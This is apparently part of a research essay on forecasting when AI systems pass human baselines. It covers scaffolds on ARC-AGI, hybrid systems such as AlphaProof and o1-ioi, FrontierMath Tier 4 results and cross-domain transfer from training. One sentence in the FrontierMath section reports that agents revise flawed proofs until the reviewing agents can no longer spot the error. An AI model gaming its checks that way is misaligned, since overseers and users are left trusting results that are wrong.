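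The system produces up to 29 candidate answers. For some, the model reads the grids as text, and for others it looks at a picture of them or writes a program that transforms them. Three copies of GPT-5.2 then read all the candidates with their reasoning, and each picks two. The system submits the two answers with the most support as its two attempts.

The public tasks contain 167 test grids. The system generated at least one correct candidate for 144 of them and solved 128. By Land's figures, submitting the two most common answers would have solved 120. On one puzzle, twelve candidates gave one wrong answer and eight gave another, but the judges picked the only correct candidate. Most of the system's success thus came from generating varied candidates, and the judges added a little more. Land tuned the system on these public tasks, but it scored only about three points lower on the semi-private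 ones, which suggests that he had not tailored it too closely to the public ones.

Who first passed 60 percent depends on the set of tasks. The Decoder's *The ARC benchmark's fall marks another casualty of relentless AI optimization* (2025) reported in November that Poetiq had beaten the human average on the public tasks, by the company's own measurement. However, a caption in the December update credits a later version with this, which reached 75 percent with GPT-5.2. TechTalks' *Beyond raw intelligence* (2025) reports that Poetiq's November system scored 54 percent on the semi-private tasks, so Land's was the first verified score above 60 percent.

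| Date | System | Score on semi-private tasks |
|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Poetiq's scaffold with Gemini 3 Pro | 54 percent |
| December 2025 | GPT-5.2 alone | 52.9 percent |
| Submitted 15 December 2025, announced 3 February 2026 | Land's scaffold | 72.9 percent |
| 5 February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 69.2 percent |
| February 2026 | Upgraded Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6 percent |
| July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 alone | 90.4 percent |

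Opus 4.6 came out two days after ARC Prize announced Land's result, according to the release date in Epoch AI's *Claude Opus 4.6*. It passed 60 percent without his scaffold. The Deep Think score in Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think* was almost 40 points above the earlier version's 45.1. That comparison does not isolate the effect of elicitation, because a company can change both the model and how it runs in one upgrade.

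The human baseline is also uncertain. *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed (updated)*, a LessWrong post, points out that it isn't clear which tasks the 60 percent figure refers to. Nine or ten people attempted each semi-private task, and on average about 4.8 of them solved it, which suggests a baseline between 48 and 53 percent. If so, Poetiq's scaffold had already crossed it in November, and GPT-5.2 alone was level with people or slightly ahead in December. The leaderboard's figure of 100 percent for a "human panel" means only that at least two people solved each task.

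People's scores also depend on the test conditions. The participants had ninety minutes and earned five dollars for each solved task, so they had an incentive to skip hard ones. With more time, or a reward for persistence, they might have scored higher.

### One model on two harnesses

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the static grids with small games that have no instructions. The player has to work out the goal and the controls. The score depends on how many actions the player needs compared with people, so trial and error that takes many actions scores poorly.

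The widely reported scores for GPT-6 Astra, 62.7 and 99.9 percent, differ in two ways. The first is from ARC Prize's Standard harness with the model's reasoning effort at maximum, and the second is from the Provider Adapter harness with the effort one or two settings lower. ARC Prize also published the scores at matching settings:

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
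| Maximum | 62.7 percent | 98.6 percent |
| Extra high | 59.3 percent | 98.4 percent |
| High | 54.8 percent | 99.9 percent |
| Medium | 38.6 percent | 98.4 percent |
| Low | 17.5 percent | 98.0 percent |
| None | 35.2 percent | 96.7 percent |

With the Standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and condenses conversations that grow too long, so Astra does not have to work out the game again before each move. On games it solved with both harnesses, Astra used 49 percent fewer tokens (the pieces of text a model reads and writes) with the Provider Adapter.

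OpenAI had found the same problem with Astra's predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that Sol scored 13.3 percent on the public games with the official harness, which discarded its reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. The same model scored 38.3 percent when its reasoning was kept and old messages were condensed. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48 percent.

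By that estimate, Sol scored below the average person with either harness. Astra scored above the average person at every effort setting with the Provider Adapter, but only at the top three settings with the Standard harness. This comparison is rough, because OpenAI made the estimate when discussing the public games and Astra's scores are for the semi-private ones. Still, whether a release crosses the human baseline can depend on the harness and effort setting, even when its weights are the same.

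ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare companies' models under the same conditions, and believes that a future general AI should be able to solve the games that way. For a comparison with people, the Provider Adapter seems fairer, since the human testers remembered their own reasoning between moves. In The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize's founder, François Chollet, accepts general settings that every customer can use but rejects a harness that contains knowledge of the benchmark's format. That rule would allow Astra's higher score but exclude scores from a scaffold like Land's, which has prompts written for ARC puzzles.

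### Two dates for one crossing

A crossing has at least two dates. One is when developers first trained weights capable of passing the human baseline, and the other is when someone found a method that got those weights to pass it. A forecaster who records only the second date may place the crossing too late.

Land submitted his finished system to ARC-AGI-2 four days after OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on 11 December 2025. He had developed his approach on earlier models that autumn, so most of the method was ready before GPT-5.2 came out. The result became public seven weeks after he submitted it, shortly before a new model passed the same mark without the scaffold.

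The date when the weights became good enough can only move earlier as people learn more. If someone finds a prompt that gets an older model past the baseline, the date moves to that model's release. A failed attempt doesn't move it later, because a better method may still exist.

A standard for "good enough" also needs a limit on cost and a way of choosing between answers. On a test with four options per question, four random guesses include the right answer about 68 percent of the time, but that doesn't mean a random guesser has matched people who score 65 percent. Land's candidates included a right answer for 86 percent of the public test grids, but his system identified or constructed one for only 77 percent.

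Traversal times change less than crossing dates. If a method shifts the start and end of a traversal back by the same amount, the time between them stays the same. On the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's scale, models took about two and a half years to get from average people to domain experts. A new method equivalent to a ninefold increase in training computation would be equivalent to about 0.8 years of growth at Redwood's rate.

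| Which models the method helps | Revised traversal time |
|---|---|
| Early and late models equally | 2.5 years |
| Only the late models | 1.7 years |
| Only the early models | 3.3 years |

The second row fits the early evidence on prompting. Davidson and colleagues found that many methods worked only once models were large enough, and that step-by-step prompting usually helped larger models more. The third row applies if developers have already trained the late models to do what the method does. Either revision is small compared with the gap between two and a half years and the decades that programs took in chess and Go.

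Those older durations have the same ambiguity. In the test of the 2013 Stockfish, the extra computing power made up 30 to 50 percent of eight years' progress, or between two and a half and four years if progress was steady. That is more than the ten months or two years for step-by-step prompting. A chess program could therefore have reached a given human level years earlier with much more time to search. AlphaCode, which DeepMind trained for programming contests, also did better with more samples per problem. Its smallest version, drawing a million samples per problem, beat a version that took about a hundred times as much computation to train but drew only a thousand samples.

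Chess games are timed, which limits how much a program can gain from searching longer. Most tests for language models have no agreed limit, so a forecaster has to set one before comparing traversals. A new chess search method also helps mainly with chess, whereas a setting that preserves a language model's reasoning could improve many kinds of long task. Several crossings may then share a method as well as a model, which makes them even less independent.

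The earlier date matters more to anyone deciding whether a model is safe to release. Davidson and colleagues suggest a safety buffer, with protective measures starting below the dangerous level of ability, because users may find better methods after the release. Extra training for a particular method typically costs less than 1 percent as much as the original training, so many more people can afford to look for improvements than to train a leading model.

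### Whether newer models absorb the methods

If developers train models to do what a scaffold used to make them do, elicitation should matter less over time. This has largely happened with step-by-step prompting. OpenAI now trains its models to reason privately before they answer, so users no longer have to ask. In 2023, Davidson and colleagues had already found that step-by-step prompting produced smaller gains in a newer set of models, though on different tests.

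The ARC-AGI-2 scores also fit this view. Land expected the gap between his type of system and its best single model to narrow, and Opus 5 alone now scores well above his system (ARC Prize, *Claude Opus 5*, 2026). However, this comparison is between models with different weights. It shows that a new model can replace an old model plus a scaffold, but a scaffold might still help the new model.

Any such help would look small on this test because Opus 5 has only 9.6 points left to gain. Land's scaffold multiplied GPT-5.2's odds of solving a task by about 2.4, a gain of 20 points. The same factor would raise Opus 5 from 90.4 to about 96 percent, a gain of only 5 or 6 points.

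Evidence from tests with more room for improvement is mixed. In Anthropic's system card for Opus 4.6, a prompt telling the model to use tools heavily and write its own tests first raised its score on SWE-bench Verified, a set of software problems, by only about half a point, to 81.4 percent. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, which covers command-line work, GPT-5.2-Codex scored 57.5 percent with a standard harness and 64.7 percent with OpenAI's own. An experimental scaffold more than doubled Opus 4.6's performance on one of Anthropic's tests of AI research.

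Elaborate scaffolds can also make performance worse. Land found that prescribing how the models should reason, or making them refine their answers repeatedly, produced less varied candidates and worse results. ARC Prize noted that one winning team in an ARC-AGI-3 competition got its best score with all its extra components switched off.

The largest recent gains came from preserving a model's reasoning on ARC-AGI-3, which nearly tripled Sol's score on the public games and added 36 points to Astra's at maximum effort. Training is unlikely to make this support unnecessary. A model can learn to reason step by step, but its weights do not record what happened three moves ago in a new game, so the harness has to supply that information. OpenAI trains its models with their earlier reasoning available, which may make them depend on it more.

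Absorption therefore seems real for prompts that tell a model how to think, but much weaker for memory and tools. A direct test would be to run one scaffold on several generations of models, using tasks that none of them had nearly mastered. If the gain fell with each generation, a forecaster could assume that a recent model's crossings happened close to its release date, while still expecting to move some older crossings to earlier dates.

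## Systems that join a language model to search or specialized training

Land changed only how his models worked on a puzzle, not their weights. Other developers train a language model for one domain, or connect it to a program that searches for solutions and checks them. Such a *hybrid system* resembles both a foundation model and a chess engine, so when it passes a human baseline, it isn't obvious which group the crossing belongs to. General models have caught up with hybrid systems within a year in mathematics and programming, but they are still behind specialized systems in chess and protein structure prediction.

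### How AlphaProof and AlphaEvolve work

AlphaProof, which Google DeepMind built to prove mathematical statements, combines a language model with the learning algorithm of AlphaZero. It writes proofs in Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step. Google DeepMind's *AI achieves silver-medal standard solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems* (2024) describes the training. A version of Google's Gemini model first translated about a million problems from ordinary language into Lean. For each problem, AlphaProof proposed steps and searched for a sequence that proved or disproved the statement, while Lean rejected any step that didn't follow. Whenever the search succeeded, training made the language model more likely to propose steps like the successful ones, which let AlphaProof solve harder problems.

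A hypothetical example shows why this cycle is powerful. If a proof needs ten steps and the model proposes the right one 10 percent of the time, it succeeds once in ten billion attempts. If training raises the rate to 50 percent, it succeeds about once in a thousand attempts, and a search can easily make that many. AlphaProof can learn from its own proofs because Lean accepts only correct ones. A model that reasons in ordinary language has far more text to learn from, but it can produce wrong steps that look right.

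AlphaEvolve, another Google DeepMind system, improves computer programs. As *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains, it keeps a population of programs, each of which encodes a possible solution to a problem. A language model edits some of the better programs. An evaluator, which the user normally supplies, runs and scores the new versions. The best ones join the population, and the cycle repeats. AlphaEvolve also keeps some variety among the programs so the search does not settle too early on one approach. The language model's weights stay the same throughout.

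An earlier hybrid, Meta's Cicero (2022), played Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players negotiate in private before they move. A planning program predicted what the other players would do and chose the moves. A language model trained on messages from online games then wrote messages that fitted the plan. In forty online games, Cicero ranked in the top 10% of participants who had played more than once.

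### How much would have to be rebuilt

One way to classify a hybrid is by how much of it developers would have to rebuild for a new domain. They would have to replace nearly all of a chess engine to make it answer questions about law, whereas GPT-4 could answer questions about both law and biology without being rebuilt.

| System | What carries over to a new domain | What developers would have to supply |
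|---|---|---|
| Cicero | general skill with English | a planning program, plus records of moves and messages |
| AlphaGeometry 2 | the general design | a new deduction program and a newly trained language model |
| AlphaProof | the training method, and Lean if the domain is mathematical | outside mathematics, a formal checker, translated problems and weeks of training |
| AlphaEvolve | the language model and the search | a problem description, a starting program and an evaluator |

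DeepMind used AlphaGeometry 2 for geometry. Its language model suggests additions to a diagram, such as an extra point, and a separate program works out what follows from them. DeepMind trained the model from scratch on artificial geometry problems, so very little of the system would be useful outside geometry.

Whether AlphaProof can be extended to a new domain depends on how different that domain is from the ones it already handles. The same system solved olympiad problems in algebra and number theory. But a version for contracts would need a program that could tell a sound legal argument from an unsound one, and nobody knows how to write such a program.

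AlphaEvolve is closer to a general system because it needs no retraining for a new problem. *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026) describes its use on software that computes with encrypted data. A programmer provides expert instructions, some starting code and an evaluator, and AlphaEvolve searches for better code. The search method can also be reproduced. *CodeEvolve* (2025) presents an open-source system of the same type that matched or beat AlphaEvolve's reported results on five of nine problems.

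However, writing the evaluator can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026), a study of how people use AlphaEvolve for mathematics, reports that experts spent many months finding the constraints and scoring rules that led the system to valid solutions. The experts therefore supplied much of the domain knowledge. AlphaEvolve cannot currently work in domains where no program can score the results, such as management.

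How much a system must be rebuilt for each new domain affects *g*, the spacing between skills. Suppose a hundred teams have a thousand domains to cover, and each team needs three months to rebuild a hybrid for a new domain. They would need ten rounds, or two and a half years, even if the method worked in every domain from the first day. A general model that needs no rebuilding could surpass people in all of those domains in one release. AlphaProof therefore belongs with the chess programs when estimating how closely crossings cluster, even though it contains a language model.

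### From silver to gold at the Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) is a yearly contest of six problems for the best school pupils. In July 2024, AlphaProof solved three of the problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved one, but neither system solved the two combinatorics problems. Two former gold medallists marked the solutions by the contest's rules and awarded 28 of 42 points. That was one point short of gold, which 58 of the 609 contestants won.

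The systems had several advantages over the contestants. People translated the problems into Lean for the systems. Contestants work in two sessions of four and a half hours, but the systems took up to three days on some problems. AlphaProof also kept training during the contest. It generated variations of a problem and learned from its proofs of them until it could solve the original. Google DeepMind did not disclose how much computation this took.

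A year later, general reasoning models reached gold level. According to Epoch AI, experimental language models such as Google's Deep Think solved every problem at the 2025 contest except the hardest. Five complete solutions are worth 35 points, which was enough for gold that year. Google's model read the problems in ordinary language and kept to the contestants' time limits, without using a formal checker such as Lean or a separate program for geometry. Google had given it a collection of good solutions and general advice on olympiad problems.

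The two results come from different sets of problems, and the total scores don show how each system did on the hardest one. AlphaProof, the hybrid, solved the hardest problem of 2024, which only five contestants solved, while the 2025 models failed on the hardest problem they faced. Before the 2025 contest, the blog Lemmata suggested that AlphaProof might be easier to scale up because it had a formal verifier. The gold-level results show that reaching gold didn't require one, though an improved AlphaProof might have reached gold too.

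### A programming contest with and without hand-made strategies

Programming allows a closer comparison because OpenAI tested both kinds of system on the same problems. *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025) describes o1-ioi, which OpenAI built for the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), a programming contest for school pupils. OpenAI started with o1, a general reasoning model, and trained it further on hard programming problems.

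Its engineers then designed a procedure for choosing which answers to submit. They split each problem into its scored parts, called subtasks, and sampled 10,000 programs for each. They ran the programs on test inputs that the model had written and grouped the programs that gave identical outputs. They ranked the groups partly by how many tests their programs failed, using a formula whose weights they had tuned on problems from earlier years. The system submitted the top-ranked programs, starting with the hardest subtasks.

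OpenAI also tested o3, a model trained with much more computation, without using this procedure. For each contest problem, o3 wrote 1,024 programs, and the researchers submitted the fifty on which it had spent the most computation.

| System | Rating on Codeforces | Score at IOI 2024, with 50 submissions per problem |
|---|---|---|
| o1 | 1673 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, extra training only | 1807 | 156, with submissions chosen at random |
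| o1-ioi, also rejecting programs that fail the public tests | 2092 | not reported |
| o1-ioi, full procedure | 2214 | 213 |
| o3 | 2724 | 395.64 |

A gold medal at the IOI required about 360 of 600 points. The o1-ioi system competed live, with the same ten hours as the contestants, and finished at the 49th percentile. OpenAI ran o3 on the problems after the contest, but the problems were newer than its training data.

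On Codeforces, the extra training raised o1's rating by 134 points, and the selection procedure raised it by another 407, mostly by rejecting programs that failed the public tests. Moving to o3 added 510 more, partly because o3 had learned to do some of the engineers' work itself. When a solution was hard to check, o3 often wrote a slow but simple program for the same problem and compared the two outputs, so nobody had to rebuild that check for the domain.

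OpenAI concludes that large-scale training can replace hand-made strategies. The comparison supports this only in part, because o3 differs from o1-ioi in training computation as well as in strategy. Testing o3 with and without the hand-made strategy would separate the two effects. OpenAI also gives no totals for computation during the contest, so it is unclear which system used more. Per problem, o3 wrote at most about a tenth as many programs as o1-ioi, but each could have taken far more reasoning.

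Hand-made strategies also remain useful for models that are not at the frontier. In *Scaling Test-Time Compute to Achieve IOI Gold Medal with Open-Weight Models*, Samadi, Ficek and colleagues (2025) used grouping and ranking to bring gpt-oss-120b, a general model whose weights OpenAI has published, to gold level at IOI 2025. *Post-Training Language Models for Gold-Medal Performance in Coding Competitions* (2026) adds specialized training and reports results for the 2025 and 2026 contests. Specialization seems to let a team with a weaker model reach a level that the strongest general models reach without it.

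o1-ioi did not reach gold with the fifty submissions per problem that contestants are allowed. It passed the gold threshold, scoring 362.14 points, only when OpenAI allowed it 10,000 submissions per problem. The general model was therefore the first of the two to reach gold under the contestants' rules. The hybrid was first only at the lower level of a median contestant, and this is uncertain because OpenAI does not report a score for o1 alone.

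### FrontierMath Tier 4

Epoch AI's benchmark FrontierMath covers mathematics well beyond the olympiads. Models solved 2 percent of the problems when it launched in late 2024, and people expected them to stay below 5 percent for years, according to *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026), whose author later wrote problems for the benchmark. Within months, models were solving 10 to 25 percent. Epoch AI responded with Tier 4, fifty problems that professors and postdocs designed as short research projects. Epoch AI thought AI might not solve some of them "for decades".

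| Date | System | Score | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| July 2025 | o4-mini | 6.3 percent | original problems |
| Late 2025 | GPT-5 Pro | 13 percent | original problems |
| March 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro | 38 percent | original problems |
| May 2026 | Google's AI co-mathematician | 48 percent | original problems, no token limit |
| September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra | 97.6 percent | corrected problems |

The first figure comes from *FrontierMath benchmark shows AI struggling with advanced mathematics* (Wolf, 2025), but other accounts put the best score at launch at about 5 percent. A score of 6.3 percent on the 48 problems that Epoch AI kept private means three correct answers. Epoch AI reports GPT-5 Pro's score in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.4 Pro's score in *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*.

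The AI co-mathematician is the only hybrid in the table. *AI co-mathematician* (Zheng, von Glehn and colleagues, 2026) describes a group of agents that run on Google's standard models. A coordinator divides a problem into parallel lines of work, other agents search the literature, write code or attempt proofs, and reviewers send flawed arguments back for revision. The system solved 23 problems, while its base model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, had solved about nine (19 percent). Google did no special training for it, so by the rebuilding test it is nearly a general system, similar to the scaffolds other developers have built around unchanged models.

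During review, agents sometimes revise a flawed proof until the reviewers can no longer find the error, although it is still there. A formal checker such as Lean would reject such a proof.

Some of the gap between the co-mathematician and its base model comes from the extra computation the co-mathematician was allowed. Epoch AI normally stops a model after a million tokens, but it gave the co-mathematician up to 48 hours per problem and no token limit. The earlier scores are not all directly comparable either. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)*, the token limit was ten times lower before November 2025, and Epoch AI later regraded some answers because of errors in two problems.

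The largest difficulty is that Astra attempted a different set of problems. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* carried a notice that a review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the whole benchmark. A month later, Epoch AI corrected twelve of the fifty Tier 4 problems and removed seven, according to its *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*. That left 43 problems, two of them public. Astra's score of 97.6 percent, which OpenAI rounds to 98, matches 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems.

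A correct answer to a faulty problem could count as wrong, so the co-mathematician's score on the old set probably understated its ability. Between 17 and 19 of the set's 48 problems later needed correction or removal, which leaves 29 to 31 sound ones. If all 23 of the co-mathematician's correct answers were on sound problems, it solved between 74 and 79 percent of them. Astra's lead would then be about 20 percentage points instead of 50.

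OpenAI also funded FrontierMath and has access to 28 of the 48 original private problems and their solutions. This access does not seem to have helped GPT-5.4 Pro, which solved 7 of those 28 problems and 11 of the 20 that OpenAI cannot see. The sources that report Astra's score do not include the same breakdown, and the share of accessible problems in the corrected set may differ.

Even a near-perfect score on Tier 4 would not show that a system can do most research mathematics. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 conjectures that were still open in August 2026 and asked models to prove or disprove them in Lean. Astra settled two of them (3 percent) with a budget of $300 per problem. A hybrid system built around formal proofs could well do better on such a test before general models catch up.

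### Where specialized systems still lead

The best chess players are still engines such as Stockfish. General language models remain weaker almost eight years after foundation models appeared.

A chess engine can examine millions of positions in the time a language model needs to write a few sentences about one. Developers also have little reason to close the gap in playing strength, since anyone can use a strong engine for free.

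In 2020, DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the three-dimensional shapes of many proteins from their amino acid sequences, often about as accurately as laboratory experiments. DeepMind designed its network for this task and trained it on experimentally measured structures. Language models have not replaced it. Its performance is hard to compare with the human range, because people determine structures by experiment and have never been good at predicting them unaided. But it shows that a specialized system can stay ahead of language models when the data and the form of the answer differ greatly from text.

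In Olympiad mathematics and contest programming, solutions are text or code, a computer can check many of them, and companies want models that are good at both. The conditions that let a hybrid improve by trial and error also let a company train a general model the same way. A hybrid can speed up this training by producing checked solutions for the general model to learn from.

A general model can also use a specialized program as a tool, which makes the comparison less clear. One of the co-mathematician's agents turned a tiling problem into a logical puzzle that standard software could solve. A language model that runs Stockfish plays superhuman chess, but the skill comes from the engine. If the model instead wrote its own engine in an afternoon, a forecaster would have good reason to call the result general, because no person would have had to rebuild anything.

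### What the lag would tell a forecaster

The lag is the time between a specialized or hybrid system reaching some level and a general model reaching the same level. Published results mostly give only limits on its length, because nobody tested general models continuously during that time.

| Domain and level | Specialized or hybrid system | General model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematical Olympiad, silver | July 2024 | by July 2025 | at most 12 months |
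| IOI 2024, 213 points | September 2024 | by February 2025 | at most 5 months |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, 48 percent | May 2026 | by September 2026 | at most 4 months |
| Chess, above the human record | 2006 | not yet | almost 8 years since foundation models began |
| Protein structure prediction | 2020 | not yet | about 6 years so far |

The median of the five lags is at most a year, but the average is still unknown because two of the lags have not ended. A forecaster who looked only at completed lags would conclude that general models always catch up quickly, just as a list of only completed traversals makes AI progress look faster than it is. The three short lags are also far from independent, because they all concern mathematics or code, and reasoning models caught up in all three cases during the same two years.

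If general models usually pass people in a domain soon after hybrids do, a hybrid's crossing is an early warning, and a forecaster can estimate the general model's date by adding the expected lag. Suppose hybrids pass people in one domain in 2024 and in another in 2026. If the lag is one year in both, general models pass people in 2025 and 2027, still two years apart. If the lag in the second domain is six years, the dates are 2025 and 2032, seven years apart. The spacing between general models' crossings therefore depends on how much the lag differs between domains, as well as on when hybrids cross.

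A forecaster should check whether a new domain resembles olympiad mathematics in relevant ways, such as having answers that a computer can verify, before assuming that general models will match a hybrid or specialized system within a year. In a domain like protein structure, such a system's success is better evidence about the task than about when general models will manage it.

A short lag makes little difference to traversal time. On the Policy Lab's scale, models take about five years to go from the level of average people to that of top performers, and adding a year would still leave that far short of the decades that chess and Go took. The choice between hybrid and general systems matters even less for takeoff as Davidson defines it, because he allows many narrow systems to do the work together and gives organisations up to a year to adapt them.

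## Whether training in one domain improves others

General models caught up with hybrid systems in mathematics and programming, two subjects that companies have trained them on heavily. The cause may be a broad ability that would also help in other subjects, or just extensive practice in these two. Correlations between scores can't distinguish these explanations, but researchers can test them by training a model in one domain and measuring whether it improves in another. They have found that improvements often carry over between subjects that were well covered in the model's earlier training data, but much less to unfamiliar ones.

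### Two routes to a general model

In *AGI safety from first principles* (2020), the AI researcher Richard Ngo distinguishes two approaches to building general AI. In the task-based approach, developers train AI separately for each task. In the generalization-based approach, they train it on a range of tasks, and it can then do new ones with little or no further training. Ngo's example of the latter is humans, who can do physics and run businesses even though evolution did not prepare them for either. He expected the task-based approach to work for tasks with plenty of data, and the generalization-based approach to matter more for jobs such as running a company.

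A foundation model could surpass people in several domains at once whether or not training in one improves the others. Suppose a company buys practice material for law, accounting and radiology, trains one model on all of it, and the model surpasses people in all three on the same day. If practice in one subject did nothing for the others, the model would be similar to three specialized systems released together. The history of chess and Go would still be a reasonable guide, and the model would remain worse than people at anything it hadn't been trained to do. But if practice in law also improved its accounting, the earlier record would contain no comparable case.

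The route also affects *g*, the spacing between skills. If people do a thousand kinds of paid work and a company can train its model for 200 of them a year, covering them all takes five years. If each trained skill also brings two untrained ones up to human level, the time falls to twenty months.

### How a transfer experiment works

To measure transfer, researchers train a model on domain A but not domain B, and test it on B before and after. A good experiment also trains one copy of the model only on answer format, to measure how much of the gain comes from format, and another directly on B, to measure how much training can raise the score. If training on A adds 6 points on B, format training adds 2, and direct training adds 20, then transfer accounts for 4 of the 18 points that don't come from format.

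Controlling for answer format can change the result considerably. *Counterexample Generation via Per-Theorem Symbolic Verifiers* (2026) describes a model trained to find counterexamples to mathematical statements. Its score on a general mathematics test rose from 13 to 65 percent, but 42 of the 52 points came during a first stage of training that also taught it the expected answer layout, which the original model had mostly failed to follow.

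Researchers also have to check that the training material does not contain the test. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) compared 1,535 training tasks with 3,251 test items, looking for copied text, near-duplicates and tasks similar in meaning to test items.

### Training on mathematics alone

*Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* (Huan, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested more than twenty reasoning models trained by other developers. Most of those that did well in mathematics had not improved in other domains. The models differed in many ways, so the researchers trained copies of one model, Qwen3-14B-Base, on the same mathematics problems by different methods.

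In supervised fine-tuning, the model learned to imitate solutions written by a larger model. In reinforcement learning, it wrote its own solutions and became more likely to repeat whatever had led to correct answers.

| Test | Before training | Imitation | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, average of four tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| Programming | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| Graduate-level science (GPQA Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
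| Medical questions | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| Planning | 10.7 | 68.6 | 65.4 |
| Conversation, instructions and common sense, average of four tests | 45.7 | 21.1 | 53.2 |

Imitation and reinforcement learning both greatly improved the model's mathematics, but imitation made it worse at programming and much worse at ordinary conversation and following instructions. Reinforcement learning improved every average score, probably because the model learned from its own answers, so training changed it less. Huan and colleagues found smaller changes in its internal activity and choice of words after reinforcement learning than after imitation.

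The planning result exaggerates the transfer. The original model scored 10.7, while both trained versions scored above 65, even the one that had got worse at so much else. The original model could probably answer many of these questions but did not put its answers in the expected form. Reinforcement learning added an average of 9.5 points on the other three reasoning tests, compared with 26 in mathematics. The 9.5-point gain is still substantial for a model trained only on mathematics.

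In a later experiment, *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) found even stronger transfer to programming. They trained copies of a smaller model, Qwen3-4B-Base, on 5,000 prompts each. They trained one copy on competition mathematics, using a program to check its final answers, and another on open-ended conversation, using a second model to score its replies by what people tend to prefer.

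| Test | Before training | Mathematics practice | Conversation practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition mathematics (MATH500) | 71.6 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| Harder competition mathematics (AIME) | 7.7 | 14.3 | 11.7 |
| Short programming problems (HumanEval) | 58.5 | 82.9 | 82.3 |
| GPQA Diamond | 43.4 | 43.4 | 49.0 |
| Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) | 4.3 | 29.9 | 61.2 |

How much training in one domain improves another depends on the direction and on the difficulty of the test. Conversation practice produced 93 percent as much gain on MATH500 as mathematics practice did, but 61 percent as much on the harder AIME problems. Mathematics practice produced 45 percent as much gain in conversation as conversation practice did, or 53 percent if the same preference model scored both copies.

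Format explains little of the MATH500 gain, because only 1.8 percent of the original model's answers were correctly reasoned but badly laid out. Yin and colleagues report this check only for MATH500, so format could explain more of the programming result. The GPQA Diamond results are also reason for caution, because mathematics practice raised the larger Qwen3 model's score by 15 points but did not raise the smaller one's.

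The choice of model can reverse the effect. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on the same mathematics data changed the scores of Qwen3 and Google's Gemma-3 in opposite directions on many tests outside mathematics. Adding programming problems to Qwen3's training improved its programming, but not all of its other skills.

### Domains that need their own training

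Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective*, covered more domains and included a comparison with training directly on the tested domain. They trained separate copies of Qwen2.5 on 3,000 examples from each of six domains: mathematics, programming, science, logic puzzles, predicting what code will do ("simulation"), and questions about tables. They tested each copy on all six.

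Performance in mathematics, programming and science improved even when the training came from another domain, but performance in logic, simulation and tables improved little without direct training. The pattern was similar for models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. Training in other domains raised scores more on easy tests than on hard ones, and barely raised them on the hardest.

Cheng and colleagues also trained the 7-billion-parameter model on harder mathematics problems. This raised its AIME score from 15.8 to 21.7 percent but lowered its HumanEval score from 82.3 to 73.1. Pushing a model towards the top of the human range in one subject may therefore reduce its ability in another.

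A seventh copy, trained on all 18,000 examples, did about as well in each domain as the copy that had specialized in it, and sometimes better. This is ambiguous evidence about transfer, because the mixed copy should have been clearly ahead if the other 15,000 examples had helped a lot. The result does show that one model can learn several skills together without much interference, which is all the task-based route requires.

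The held-out domains were also not completely separate from the training, because the researchers kept the version of each copy with the best average across thirteen tests, including tests from domains that copy had not practised. This could make transfer look slightly better than it was.

Transfer is less consistent when a model has to act over many steps. *Can RL Improve Generalization of LLM Agents?* (2026) found that training agents in one simulated environment usually improved their performance in others, but much less than in the training environment, and sometimes made it worse. *Gym-V* (2026) reports similar results for visual tasks. Training on one multi-step game did little to improve performance on most others. Some training also taught the model a default strategy that worked in one domain but failed in another.

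Training in one skill may not improve even a closely related one. In *Parallel-SFT* (2026), reinforcement learning in one programming language brought losses or only small gains in another. But *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) reports that the model Kimi K2.7 Code improved on all six external programming tests after training on 1,700 expert-written tasks. The gains ranged from 4.7 to 20 percentage points. The largest was on a test of twenty long projects, where the model solved five instead of one. These results don't show whether the training helped outside programming.

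### What the model already knew

All these experiments start with a model pretrained on an enormous amount of text. When training in mathematics improves its programming, the model may be learning something common to both, or the training may be helping it use programming skills from pretraining. Cheng and colleagues favour the second explanation for mathematics, programming and science, which are common in pretraining text. They did not measure how much of each domain the models had seen, so this remains a hypothesis.

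In the experiment by Yin and colleagues, most of the gains in mathematics and programming came within the first 1,000 prompts, and mathematics and conversation prompts improved programming almost equally. A thousand mathematics problems can hardly teach a model to program, so it must have learned most of what it needed earlier.

Another way to check is to give the original model more attempts. Cheng and colleagues compared how often the original and trained models got at least one of several attempts right. On AIME, the original 7-billion-parameter model caught up with its trained version at 64 attempts, so training had mainly made correct answers more frequent. On logic-grid puzzles, which are probably rarer in pretraining text, the trained version could solve puzzles that the original still missed after many attempts, but it had been trained on this kind of puzzle.

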